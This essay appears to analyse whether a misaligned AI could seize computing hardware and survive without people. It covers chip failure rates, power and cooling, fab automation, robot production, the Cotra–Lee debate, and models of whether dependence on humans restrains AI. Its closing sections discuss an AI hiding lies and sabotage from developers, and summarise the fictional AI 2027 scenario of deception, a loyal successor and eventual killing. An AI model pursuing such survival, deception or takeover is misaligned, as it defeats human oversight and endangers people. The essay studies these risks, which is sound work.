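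The AI could also leave most of the chips switched off as spares. If it ran a tenth of its stock at a time and lost 9% of the running chips each year, it would use up 0.9% of the original stock annually, and the spares would last about 100 years. Stored electronics also age, and something would have to install the spares. But an AI that needs only a small part of the hardware it captured could keep running far longer than one would expect from the half-lives in the table.

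As an AI's hardware aged, training would suffer first. Developers regularly save an unfinished model in case training is interrupted, and this can take up 12–43% of the training time, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. An AI with ageing hardware would lose more time this way and might give up on training very large successors. Running copies of a trained model don't have to stay in step with one another, so a fault would stop only the copies on the affected machines.

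### Power, cooling and networks

A data centre full of working chips cannot run without power, just as a captured fab cannot run without gas. Most data centres have diesel generators, but typically only enough fuel for a day or a few days.

Nobody has tried leaving a national grid without staff, so estimates of how long it would last are guesses. Gas and coal plants would stop when their fuel ran out. Dams, wind turbines and solar farms need no fuel deliveries, but faults on the power lines could cut them off from the data centres, and no crews would be there to reconnect them.

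A small AI could escape this limit more easily than a large one. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. A 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 80 watts over day and night, so nine panels and some batteries could keep one chip running. Running 100,000 chips would take nearly 900,000 panels, not counting those needed for cooling.

Cooling can fail even faster than power. A rack of AI servers that gives off 100 kilowatts would heat 100 litres of water by 40°C in under three minutes if the water stopped circulating. The chips would probably survive, because they slow down and then shut off when they get too hot. But pumps wear out, filters clog and coolant leaks, and chips that have shut off are useless until someone restores the cooling. These repairs are much simpler than making a chip, so mechanics or capable robots could do them with ordinary parts.

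Network equipment inside a data centre seems to be the smallest problem. Each month at the Chinese company Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail, and 0.051% of those switches crash or have critical errors, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. If all these faults were permanent and nobody repaired them, about 93% of the links and 94% of the switches would still work after ten years. Alibaba also connects each server to two switches, so one failure doesn't cut it off. Even so, at these rates a large training job crashes once or twice a month. Connections between data centres are more vulnerable, since storms and diggers damage the cables and crews have to go out to repair them.

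Without helpers, an AI would therefore probably lose power and cooling within days or weeks, and its chips over years. The parts that fail soonest are also the easiest to replace. The same is true in a captured fab, where the gases would run out before the scanners failed but would be easier to replace.

### Decades or months

In a long debate in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter argued that many people who expect AI to wipe out humanity assume it could solve its supply problems almost at once. He expected robots, solar cells and chips to stop working within weeks or months if modern industry disappeared.

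Byrnes asked him to imagine that everyone suddenly died and left behind one AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and could repair each other. Solar cells work for 30 years, he wrote, and people report that GPUs last for decades. The AI would also keep them free of dust and well below their rated temperature. Byrnes asked what exactly would break within months.

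The commenter answered that the power would fail, probably within days and at most within two weeks. He cited two Reddit threads, one from a zombie survival forum. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. He added that home solar systems often shut down when the grid does, but that a good electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries and other common parts. The commenter said he had missed the solar panel, and agreed that an AI independent of the grid could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

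Byrnes and the commenter were mostly discussing different AIs. Byrnes had in mind one that could start from a single chip, while the commenter was thinking of one that filled large data centres. The commenter was probably right that, for the larger system, the grid would fail long before the chips did.

Byrnes's claim that GPUs last for decades is less certain. Failure rates from data centres suggest that most heavily used AI chips would fail sooner. But the AI in his scenario doesn't need any particular chip to last, because he thought it could find hundreds of millions of them. If it started with 100 million and lost 9% a year, it would still have about 10 million after 24 years. If it lost 20% a year, it would be down to about 10 million after ten years.

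Neither Byrnes nor the commenter thought an AI takeover was impossible, but they still disagreed about timing. The commenter expected an AI to need at least a year of experiments in the physical world before it could do without human logistics, and thought people could use that year to stop it. Byrnes thought the AI could get what it needed from people much sooner.

### How many chips it would need

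What a misaligned AI would gain by seizing computing hardware depends largely on how many chips it takes to run one capable AI. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI that works more like the human brain, and guesses that it could match a person's ability and speed on roughly one gaming GPU. He has no working example of such an AI, and today's leading models need far more computing power.

Another commenter thought his guess was much too low. The brain has around 100 trillion connections between its neurons. If an AI needed one byte of memory for each, it would need 100 terabytes, the combined memory of 1,250 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Treating a connection in the brain as one number in a model is a very rough comparison, and an efficient design might need far fewer numbers.

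If Byrnes is right, such an AI would be much harder to cut off. People resisting it could watch every large data centre and still miss a copy on a home computer. The AI would also have little need to seize data centres, except to run more copies or to keep others from using them.

An AI that was alone on Earth could run far more copies of itself under one estimate than under the other. Suppose it began with 10 million chips as good as H100s and lost 9% of them a year. After 24 years it would have about a million. Those could run a million copies of a human-level AI if each copy needed one chip, but only 800 if each needed 1,250. TSMC's workforce is about 100 times larger than 800.

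## Whether an AI could run the chip supply chain itself

An AI that can't make new chips will see its stock shrink, even if each copy of the AI needs only a few. If robots under its control could make chips, it could replace the ones it lost and would no longer need people. Some people therefore say that an AI can't capture computing power until it can replicate the supply chain behind it.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because an AI could seize existing chips, or control fabs that people still ran, long before that. It could not manage without people until later. Even then, it would need only enough production to replace the chips that fail, not the whole supply chain, which makes chips for everything from phones to cars.

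An AI could need only a small amount of chip production to replace the chips it loses. Suppose it has 10 million chips the size of an H100 and loses 9% of them a year, so it must replace 900,000. About 60 such chips fit on a wafer, and at a yield of 45% about 27 of them work. The AI would therefore need about 33,000 wafers a year, or 2,800 a month, which is 0.4% of Taiwan's capacity for logic chips below 20 nm. It would also have to make memory chips. But a small production line needs nearly as many kinds of machines and chemicals as a large one, and someone or something would have to make each of them.

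### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, named this threshold "self-sufficient AI". She defined it as a population of AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She proposed it as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence, which is defined so loosely that some people think AI has already reached it.

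Her post describes a long list of work:

- Robots would have to repair the power plants, the grid and the buildings that house the chips.
- To make more chips, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and print and etch circuits on them.
- The AI systems could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same hardware. Later they would need new data centres and new sources of power.
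- Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

Cotra's definition is demanding because it includes growth and eventually new science. An AI that could only replace the 900,000 chips that break each year would not meet it, but might still survive for a very long time. An AI could therefore stop needing people somewhat before it met the definition.

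The definition depends on what people have let AI do as well as on what it can do. If an AI could run power plants but human crews still ran them, the crews' sudden deaths might leave the AI without the robots it needed. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry for more than a couple of years once the technology was ready, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work.

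She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years, and more likely than not will exist within ten.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published by the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2026, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee differ by decades on when AI could be self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

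Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but Cotra mostly blames their control software, while Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so developers have no such data to train them on. She also gave the usual reply, that robots might combine different sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for the weaknesses of cameras.

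Some evidence supports Cotra's view. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) point out that better software has often compensated for poor robot hardware. The company Physical Intelligence, for example, has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Lee also conceded that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Such a redesign is realistic in a fab because a few toolmakers design nearly all the equipment.

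Lee's stronger objection is that robots take a long time to become reliable and need frequent repairs. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots were delivering lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still rare in most places. Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but the last 1% took far longer than people expected. A humanoid prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

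The number of robots at work depends on how many are made each year and how long they last. At a steady output of 10 million a year, the workforce would level off at 100 million if each robot lasted ten years, 10 million if it lasted one year, and about 190,000 if it lasted a week.

A robot with a broken elbow motor needs repair rather than replacement, and other robots might do the repairs. If every ten hours of work caused one hour of repairs, the robots would spend a tenth of their time on repairs, and if it caused ten hours, they would have no time for anything else. Nobody has published repair rates for humanoids doing years of heavy work, which is one reason the two forecasts can differ so much.

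### How automated fabs are in 2026

Chip factories are a favourable place for an AI to start, because people there already rarely handle wafers. Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026) describes about 700 sealed pods that carry wafers along overhead tracks in TSMC's Arizona plant. The plant still employs around 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff.

*Semiconductor Fabs III*, written by an engineer at a less advanced fab, describes how software and people divide the work. A central system sends each batch of 25 wafers to an available machine after checking thousands of settings and the machine's recent test results. It selects the recipe and adjusts it using measurements from an earlier step. If a film seems too thick, a good system measures it again before alerting anyone. People diagnose failed machines, take them apart, replace parts and decide which experiments to run.

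TSMC says in its 2025 annual report that it uses AI to schedule production, detect failing equipment and inspect wafers for defects. It is also introducing robots, but presents them as a way to make its employees more productive.

Maintenance is the largest gap. Machines need regular inspection, cleaning, calibration and new parts, and technicians still do most of this by hand, according to Shim's *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, an April 2026 summary of a study by the chip industry's trade association. More than 97% of the logistics for machine parts is unsuitable for robots. The 79 people surveyed for the study, from companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix, expected automated maintenance to take 8.23 years on average, and about half said ten, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*.

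SEMI blames a lack of common standards more than a lack of technology. Toolmakers arrange their machines and record data in different ways, and suppliers pack spare parts for human hands. That counts against Cotra's expectation that adoption would lag behind ability by only a couple of years. But these obstacles matter most for specialised robots. A robot that could see and handle objects as well as a technician could open the same packages and reach into the same machines. SEMI also writes standards, so it has a reason to emphasise the need for them.

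Chipmakers have more ambitious plans. In March 2026 Samsung showed a video in which a wheeled robot brings parts to a humanoid, which then inspects a faulty machine, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026). Cleanroom Technology reports another chipmaker's plan in *SK Hynix to build AI‑driven autonomous fab by 2030*, and TrendForce says SK Hynix is testing AI agents in production equipment this year. Lam Research has already put a maintenance robot that works alongside technicians into a customer's production fab, its head says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*. None of these companies claims to run a leading-edge fab without staff.

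### Could an AI learn what the engineers know?

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because it would have lost what thousands of people in Taiwan know, such as which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. She added that future AI might be good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

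A fab produces a lot of data that an AI could learn from. *Semiconductor Fabs III* describes a hypothetical fab with 1,000 machines, each reporting 250 signals at 500 kilobytes an hour per signal. That comes to 125 gigabytes an hour, or roughly 1,000 terabytes a year. Technicians also type notes on what they found when they opened a machine, such as a sticking part, and what they replaced. An AI trained on years of these signals and notes could learn many of the connections between symptoms and causes that engineers learn from experience.

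But the records are uneven. In a mature fab, most measurements show that nothing is wrong, and some technicians write better notes than others. An AI would also need the knowledge of companies that polish mirrors or mix photoresist, which may record less of their skill than a fab does.

Trial and error would also be slow, even for a very intelligent AI. According to the companion post *Semiconductor Fabs II*, a fab takes an average of 1 to 1.5 days to process each layer. A chip with 80 layers therefore takes 80 to 120 days, and ten full rounds of trials in sequence would take about 2.2 to 3.3 years. An AI could shorten this by testing a few steps at a time and running many experiments at once. Greater intelligence would help most by reducing the number of rounds needed.

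Lee's guess that it would take decades therefore seems too long for an AI restarting a process it had already watched for years. The guess is more plausible for an AI that had only textbooks to learn from.

### Would anyone pay to automate all of it?

Cotra's forecast depends on companies wanting to do most of this work themselves before any AI needs it. Lee was not sure they would. He said replacing a fab's workers would save their wages but might not make the machines run much faster. He assumed fabs had already automated most routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix things.

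TSMC's accounts support part of his argument. The company took in NT$3.81 trillion in 2025 with more than 80,000 employees, or about US$1.5 million per employee, so wages are a small share of what a fab earns. With that much revenue per employee, a staff shortage can also be expensive. If a lack of trained people delayed a new fab by a year, TSMC would lose a year of that fab's output. Collier pointed out that this shortage comes up whenever Americans discuss making more chips at home, and Cotra expects demand for AI chips to outgrow what TSMC can supply.

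Companies therefore have a strong reason to automate whatever slows expansion, including training and fault-finding, but much less reason to replace the last technicians who do awkward jobs cheaply and well. If expertise is the bottleneck, as Lee suspects, an AI adviser could remove it while people still did the manual work. Companies seeking profit could thus automate most of a fab but leave it dependent on people.

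### The jobs outside the fab

The same problem is larger further up the supply chain. Collier asked how anyone could separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy, since chips also need ores, transport and thousands of components. Lee listed jobs such as logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and crawling under buildings to connect them. People do these jobs all over the world. If a mine in Chile has one task that its machines can't do, a person has to be there to do it.

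Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the physical work, so that nobody would need to build a special robot for each small job. She expects robotics to develop as software did. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but later a single kind of AI learned to write essays, answer history questions and write code at around the same time, because developers had trained it on very broad data.

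Lee expects companies to use specialised machines for 95–99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. A robot arm bolted to the factory floor is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid robot, but somebody has to bring it the parts. This arrangement could be best for the companies and still leave an AI dependent on a very large number of people.

Any estimate of how many people an AI would still need is a guess. Cotra thinks that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee did not dispute it. If the true number is 30 million and machines take over 99% of their work, the AI still needs 300,000 people, or 3,000 if machines take over 99.99%. Cotra asked whether an AI civilisation with millions of robots might get by with only thousands of humans. Lee thought it would take more, because the remaining tasks are so scattered, but he didn't know whether the number was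 in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

Those estimates suggest that self-sufficiency will arrive gradually. An AI might need no people in its fabs while still needing many in mines and on power lines. China's effort to replace foreign suppliers has been similarly uneven. It makes good etching machines but hardly any photoresist.

### People directed by AI

An AI that still needed people for physical work might not need their expertise. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, predicts that very rapid industrial growth would begin this way. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they did, advise them in real time and coordinate large projects.

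Forethought estimates that AI guidance for human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. It reasons that the best manual workers are perhaps 2–6 times as productive as the average, that the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and that the manual workforce might double as AI took over office jobs. These gains overlap, since good firms are productive partly because they have good workers. They would also be smaller at a fab than at a building site, because a fab's scanners already run day and night, and better advice to technicians can't make them print ten times as many wafers.

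The greater benefit for a fab would be replacing lost expertise. An AI that understood the process could guide a newcomer through a repair that now requires an experienced engineer. TSMC employees already use smart wearables to work with colleagues elsewhere, so the equipment exists. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything humans do, though he hopes people would refuse.

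This route needs no breakthrough in robot bodies, but it works only while enough people cooperate. It would give an AI a steady supply of chips, and perhaps enough time to build robots.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought expects robots to replace the human workers next. Once robots can do every job involved in making robots, the robot workforce can copy itself. The robots would do this collectively, in many factories that make parts for the machines that make other machines, much as industry does now.

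The speed of this process depends on how long the workforce takes to double. Forethought made two rough estimates, both assuming today's machines under the control of very capable AI:

- American manufacturing produces goods each year worth about half of its buildings and equipment. If all of that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.
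- A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace could earn about $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly is expensive, which raises the figure to one or two years, and savings on human office work bring it back down to about one.

The main text therefore gives roughly a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years", so even Forethought isn't very sure. Both methods also use averages for ordinary manufacturing, while chip factories and the companies that make EUV optics grow more slowly. A robot workforce that needs chips can't keep doubling for long unless its chip supply doubles too.

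As robots became cheaper to make, the doublings would speed up. Forethought's evidence from other industries suggests that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take about five and a half years instead of ten. Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that nature can build complicated things quickly, but a lens factory might still take much longer.

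*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes a bolder guess: that an AI secretly in charge of one country could build an industry run by robots in about a year, with chip fabs as the main difficulty. TSMC took more than four years to open a single fab in Arizona, even though all its suppliers cooperated.

### How fast robot production could grow

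Denain and Rivière studied a more immediate problem: how fast people could make robots if robots suddenly became very useful. They estimated yearly output three years after a hypothetical jump in demand at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly output by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
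| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million as a central estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

They based these ranges partly on wartime production. American fighter production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8 a year after it. In the cases they found most comparable, annual growth factors rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times their earlier level. They also looked at what would run out first. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West.

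The scarcest components are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If all current world output went to humanoids, it would be enough for about 500,000 a year. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers each, and Tesla's current humanoid has roughly 50 actuators in each hand. Still, reducers are far easier to make than chips, because they need no cleanroom and their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres.

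The doubling time matters more than the starting point. Growing from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million is a thousandfold increase, which takes about ten doublings. That would take ten years if output doubled once a year and five if it doubled twice a year. It would take 80 years at the rate of ordinary factory arms, whose output doubles about every eight years.

Production of humanoid robots has recently doubled twice a year, but Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. If output doubled once a year and the robots lasted, factories would have made about 20 million in total by the time they were making 10 million a year. That is close to the number of people Cotra thinks AI needs now, and a robot could work more hours than a person.

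By this measure, the factories her ten-year forecast requires are possible, but the forecast also requires robots good enough to create the demand. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all of a human's abilities to hundreds of millions of affordable robots. Denain and Rivière's numbers suggest the factories could grow somewhat faster than that. They assume ordinary human management and leave out robots that build robots, so an AI in charge might do better. But they also assume existing suppliers and willing workers, which an AI acting against people's wishes might not have.

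### Simpler ways to make chips

An AI might also be able to make fewer things. Chipmakers choose methods that keep costs low at high volume, even though those methods depend on thousands of suppliers. An AI with no competitors could use slower, more wasteful methods that need fewer special machines.

The AI could, for example, make older 28 nm chips, whose looser tolerances make every machine easier to build. If a wafer of these chips did one-twentieth as much computing as a wafer of advanced chips, the line in the earlier example would have to process 56,000 wafers a month instead of 2,800 to replace the same computing power. The chips would also use far more electricity. China cannot yet supply by itself everything that even a 28 nm line needs.

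Electron-beam lithography would eliminate the need for a scanner. It uses a narrow beam of electrons to draw the circuit directly on the resist, so it needs no photomask, EUV light source or special mirrors. Mask makers already use such machines to write their masks. But the process is slow because the beam draws a pattern bit by bit, while a scanner prints a whole chip's pattern in one sweep.

The time to write one layer is roughly the charge the resist needs divided by the beam current. A 30-centimetre wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres. If the circuit covers half of it and the resist needs 30 millionths of a coulomb per square centimetre, the beam has to deliver about 0.011 coulombs. This takes 12 days at a current of 10 billionths of an ampere, or about three hours with a many-beam machine whose total current is one millionth of an ampere. An EUV scanner that exposes 200 wafers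 an hour takes 18 seconds.

Suppose that 20 layers of each chip are too fine for simpler equipment, and the AI needs 2,800 wafers a month:

| Method for the finest layers | Time per wafer | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | 6 minutes | 1, running less than half the time |
| Electron beam, many beams | About 59 hours | About 230 |
| Electron beam, single beam | About 245 days | About 23,000 |

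No commercial chipmaker would accept the lower rows of the table. An AI that needed replacement chips and had decades to make them might accept them, especially if it could operate with fewer chips. A stronger beam current would speed up the work, but it would also blur the beam because electrons repel one another. The AI would still need machines to deposit and etch films, clean the wafers and check the results.

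Designers of self-copying workshops face the same obstacle on a smaller scale. A machine shop can make most of its own parts from steel, and by the 19th century toolmakers had learned to make precise tools with less precise ones. But the shop still has to get its electronics from outside. Simpler lithography could remove the hardest part of the chip supply chain, but the AI would still have to supply many ordinary parts.

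### Biological and molecular machines

An AI might invent a substitute for both humanoid robots and chip fabs. Cotra suggests that AI systems could eventually run inside microscopic machines that, like bacteria, copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. In the debate, she imagined very capable AI in a data centre directing laboratory research by people and robots until they had created small, partly biological machines. She doesn't think anyone can give this a very low probability.

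Small machines can copy themselves without a worldwide supply chain, as bacteria do. They should also grow fast, because they have more surface for their volume than large machines and so can take in materials more quickly. Forethought therefore puts nanotechnology, building with machines at a very small scale, at the end of the industrial explosion it describes.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios* argues that programmed organisms could carry out tasks for an AI, but that its computations could not move into living material. If so, organisms might replace some robots, but the AI would still need fabs. Molecular computers would remove that need, but nobody has built one that could run a modern AI model.

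Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to run the chip supply chain itself, though he thinks it might take decades. He compares robots to aircraft, which outperform birds in many ways, although engineers are nowhere near building one that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a bird. Robots made of steel and plastic may be just as far from having fingers that heal after a cut.

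This route is the hardest to forecast because it depends on discoveries rather than on factories that people can count. It could make the whole chip supply chain irrelevant, perhaps with little warning. Forecasters who assign it a substantial probability will have shorter timelines than they would if they considered only the state of robotics, which explains part of the gap between Cotra's and Lee's timelines.

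### What would settle the dispute

Cotra and Lee would both track how many humanoid robots companies make and how good they are. Lee would look especially at their cost and how easy they are to repair, while Cotra wants a graph of how robot hands improve over time. She would move her forecast later if general-purpose robots made no progress over the next few years.

If specialised robots take over more and more factory work while humanoids remain rare, Lee would take this as a sign that people will keep an essential role. But Cotra would count it as progress towards self-sufficiency, because any machine that takes over a task reduces the number of people an AI needs.

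Cotra most wants someone to measure how many people AI systems still need. A research team could record what people do at each stage of producing AI chips and electricity, estimate how many of them could disappear without affecting the AI systems, and repeat the count every year. A fall in the number needed from tens of millions to one million would support Cotra. If it stayed in the millions while fabs became nearly empty, Lee would be right about the jobs outside them.

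Fabs could supply some evidence sooner. SK hynix's 2030 target will be a useful check if the company reports how many hours of maintenance people still do per thousand wafers. A chipmaker could also test how long a line keeps producing good chips with nobody inside, and whether robots can restart it after a breakdown. To test how much tacit knowledge matters, it could give an AI a crew of newcomers and the records of an unfamiliar process, with no help from experienced engineers, and measure how long the yield takes to recover.

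## Whether dependence on humans would restrain an AI

An AI that needs people to make its chips and repair its power lines has a reason not to harm them. But people who find this reassuring may be claiming that such an AI would not kill the people it needs, that it would not seize power over them, or that it would not act against them in any way.

Dependence on humans is a good reason to think an AI would not kill everyone, since its hardware would soon stop working without people to maintain it. It is a weaker reason to think any particular person would be safe. If AI systems need 30 million people, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, that is about 0.4% of humanity. Those workers need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the real number is higher, but it may still exclude most people.

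Dependence does much less to stop an AI from seizing power. Most of the occupiers Liberman studied profited from ruling people whose work they needed. An AI that needs technicians and knows they could cut off its electricity has an extra reason to want control over them.

Dependence on humans does least to prevent smaller hostile acts, such as lying to developers, stealing money or sabotaging safety research. These acts don't interrupt the supply of chips or electricity unless someone notices them, so an AI that depends on people has a reason to hide them, but not necessarily to avoid them.

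### How much an AI would give up for human help

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a mathematical model to ask when mutual need would keep people at least as well off as they were before AI. Humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and each side acts as a single bargainer. If the AI doesn't care about people, it gives them resources only to get their help or to avoid a fight. Three quantities then matter:

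- The AI's dependence, written 1 − *θ*, is the fraction of its output that it would lose without human help.
- The cost of conflict, *γ*, is the further fraction that people could make it lose if bargaining failed.
- The share humans need, *x*ₕ, is the share of resources that would leave them as well off as before AI. They could survive on less.

Mohseni's Theorem 1 says that the AI would prefer a deal that leaves people better off than before AI only if

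(1 − *θ*) + *γ* > *x*ₕ.

Suppose the AI could produce 100 units with all the world's resources and full human help, but only 70 without the help, so its dependence is 0.3. If a conflict would reduce its output by another 10 units, it would end up with 60, so it would rather give people up to 40% of the resources than fight. If they need 20%, a deal is possible, because 0.3 + 0.1 is greater than 0.2.

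Now suppose robots take over most human work, and the AI can produce 95 units alone. Its dependence falls to 0.05. It would have 85 units after a conflict, so it would give people at most 15%. The sum, 0.15, is less than the 0.2 people need, so the restraint fails. People might still live on 15%, but they would be worse off than before AI existed.

The share people need, *x*ₕ, can also fall. In Mohseni's calculations, it is 1 divided by how many times more productive AI has made the resources in human hands. A fivefold improvement lowers the share to 20%, and a tenfold improvement lowers it to 10%, so the 15% would be enough again. But if dependence and the cost of conflict both reach zero, greater productivity doesn't help, because the AI loses something on every unit it leaves to people.

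Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Suppose they need 20% of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI but would keep working for 10%. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them 10%, as long as a conflict would leave them with even less. By Mohseni's formula, their welfare would then be about 62% of its level before AI. An AI could impoverish people in this way even if it couldn't produce anything without them.

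The help also has to be hard to get elsewhere. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply the same input, competition drives each group's gain to zero. So the few people who can polish EUV mirrors might bargain well, but truck drivers might not, even though the AI needs them just as much.

For the theorem, Mohseni assumes rather than proves that the AI's dependence on people will fall, and that any damage people can do will shrink relative to what the AI can produce. A raid that destroys ten data centres removes 10% of an AI's capacity if it has 100 of them, but only 1% if it has 1,000. These assumptions are plausible if capable robots arrive, but people might keep finding new work that machines can't do.

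If both kinds of leverage disappear, the AI must give enough weight to human welfare for people to stay better off than they were before AI. Suppose it places weight *α* on human welfare and 1 − *α* on its own goal, and can get *κ* units of that goal from all the resources. Mohseni finds that *α* must be at least *κx*ₕ/(*κx*ₕ + *b*), where *b* is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in his units. With *x*ₕ at 0.2, the minimum is 0.76 when *κ* is 10 and 0.97 when it is 100. These numbers depend on how one measures the two goals. The rise towards 1 assumes that the value of resources to the AI keeps growing faster than AI makes human resources more productive. An AI with modest goals could give human welfare much less weight, and if it wanted nothing that people had, it might leave them alone.

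### Could law and trade protect people?

Some thinkers expect people to stay safe even after they have little to offer. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2009 compared the arrival of very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs the locals to respect property. Hanson thought people could live well on what they owned if the robots applied the same law to people as to each other.

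This idea is appealing because robots would have their own reasons to keep the law. If a robot can take a person's house, other robots may wonder whether their own property is safe. But they could also agree on one law for themselves and another for people. European settlers in North America upheld property rights among themselves while taking land from the people already there. Mohseni adds that somebody has to enforce the law once people can't. If the enforcer is an AI, people would again depend on that AI's goals.

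Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, much as companies can. They begin with a game in which humans and AI each choose whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

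Salib and Goldstein propose keeping the peace through many ordinary contracts. A contract not to fight wouldn't work, because the winner could destroy the courts meant to enforce it. Under an ordinary contract, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the agreement. In their example, each completed trade raises each side's payoff by 2. An AI would gain 2,000 more by attacking peaceful humans than by leaving them alone, so it would do better by keeping the peace if it expected more than 1,000 future trades. But if it expected robots to replace its human partners after 200 trades, it would give up only 400 by attacking to gain that 2,000.

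Salib and Goldstein set aside AI systems so powerful that they may not need anything from people. Their best reply to the worry about these later systems is that comparative advantage could keep AIs in need of people for a long time. Suppose a robot can spend an hour either repairing two pumps or doing other work worth 100 units, while a person needs two hours to repair the pumps. Although the robot is faster, its owner still gains by paying the person less than 100 units for the repairs while the robot does the other work.

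This shows why an AI might trade with people instead of ignoring them, but not why it would trade instead of taking what they own. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who is optimistic about jobs but makes an exception if energy can be turned into computing power, because it could then be profitable to starve people and use the energy for more AI. The person who repairs pumps is safe only while the work is worth more to the AI than the land and energy that person uses, or while the AI would lose too much by attacking.

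Contracts could still help while AI systems depend on people. They would give an AI a lawful way to get computing time and a reason not to risk losing it. They are most useful when both sides expect to trade for a long time, and become less useful as the AI gets closer to making its own chips.

### Waiting

An AI that depends on people now can prepare for a time when it doesn't. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes how this might happen. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds an AI called Agent-4, which learns to pursue its own growth and influence instead of the goals its developers intended. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from its data centre. If OpenBrain continues to trust it, the company will let it design the next system, Agent-5, and Agent-4 can make Agent-5 loyal to itself.

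By December 2027, Agent-5 advises much of the American government. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could still "pull the plug", so it gains influence by lobbying and giving good advice. In 2028 it directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build robot factories. By the end of that year the United States and China are producing a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs then design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which waits until mid-2030 to kill nearly everyone because each gain in power makes success more certain.

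In this story the AI deceives people while it still needs them completely, has effectively taken control by the end of 2027, and kills them only after robots have replaced them. Dependence delays the killing by about two and a half years but prevents neither the deception nor the loss of control. People willingly build the factories that make them unnecessary, because the economy is booming and each government fears the other.

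The scenario is a story, so it can't show that an AI would behave this way. Its writers compare predicting such a system to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The scenario may also have the robots arriving too early. Its million robots a month is 12 million a year, while Denain and Rivière thought 5–10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, though the scenario also counts other kinds of robots and has a superhuman AI managing production. If the robots took longer, the AI could still follow the same plan later.

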